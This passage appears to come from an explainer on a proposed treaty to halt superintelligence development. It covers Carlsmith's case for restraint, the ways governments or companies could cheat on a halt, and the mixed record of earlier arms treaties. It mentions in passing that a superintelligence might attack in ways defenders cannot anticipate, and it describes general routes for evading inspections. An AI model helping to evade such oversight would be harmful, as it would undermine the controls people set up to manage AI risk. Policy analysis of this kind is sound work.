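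Carlsmith sees a case for restraint despite these drawbacks. He wants governments to develop the ability to stop even if they don't use it yet, and to keep weighing the benefits of each further delay against its drawbacks. He also opposes giving up alignment research to campaign only for a ban, because the research could help whether or not a ban succeeds.

### Anticipating people who cheat

Enforcing a halt also requires people to anticipate how an opponent might evade it. A company might spread its chips among sites just below the size limit, a government might hide a project on a military base, or someone might develop a kind of AI that the rules don't cover. Treaty drafters can't list every way to evade a halt, just as defenders can't list every way a superintelligence might attack.

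Human cheats are easier to anticipate than a superintelligent AI because they are no cleverer than the inspectors and have much the same knowledge. Under current methods, they also need large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can track without working out the rest of the plan. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to prefer legal, paid work, and hope that some would report a secret project because they feared it themselves. Even if inspectors missed a project at first, they could still stop it if they discovered it before it succeeded, and then change the rules. The treaty would let its technical body tighten some limits immediately for 30 days before the Executive Council had to agree.

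The record of earlier treaties is mixed. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years that violated a treaty it had signed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence as dangerous as a full nuclear war.

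The risk that a secret project succeeds also grows the longer a halt lasts. If such a project had a 2% chance of succeeding each year, it would have about a 6% chance over three years and a 33% chance over twenty. This is another reason to think a short halt is more realistic than a long one, although a short halt would be enough only if researchers solved alignment in that time.

AI could also make it harder to anticipate how people will cheat. A government could use its existing models to find gaps in the inspections, or to design training methods that work on small, scattered clusters. Inspectors could use AI too, but they would fail if they missed even one serious attempt. They are therefore most likely to keep up if a halt begins before AI is much better than people at planning ways around it.
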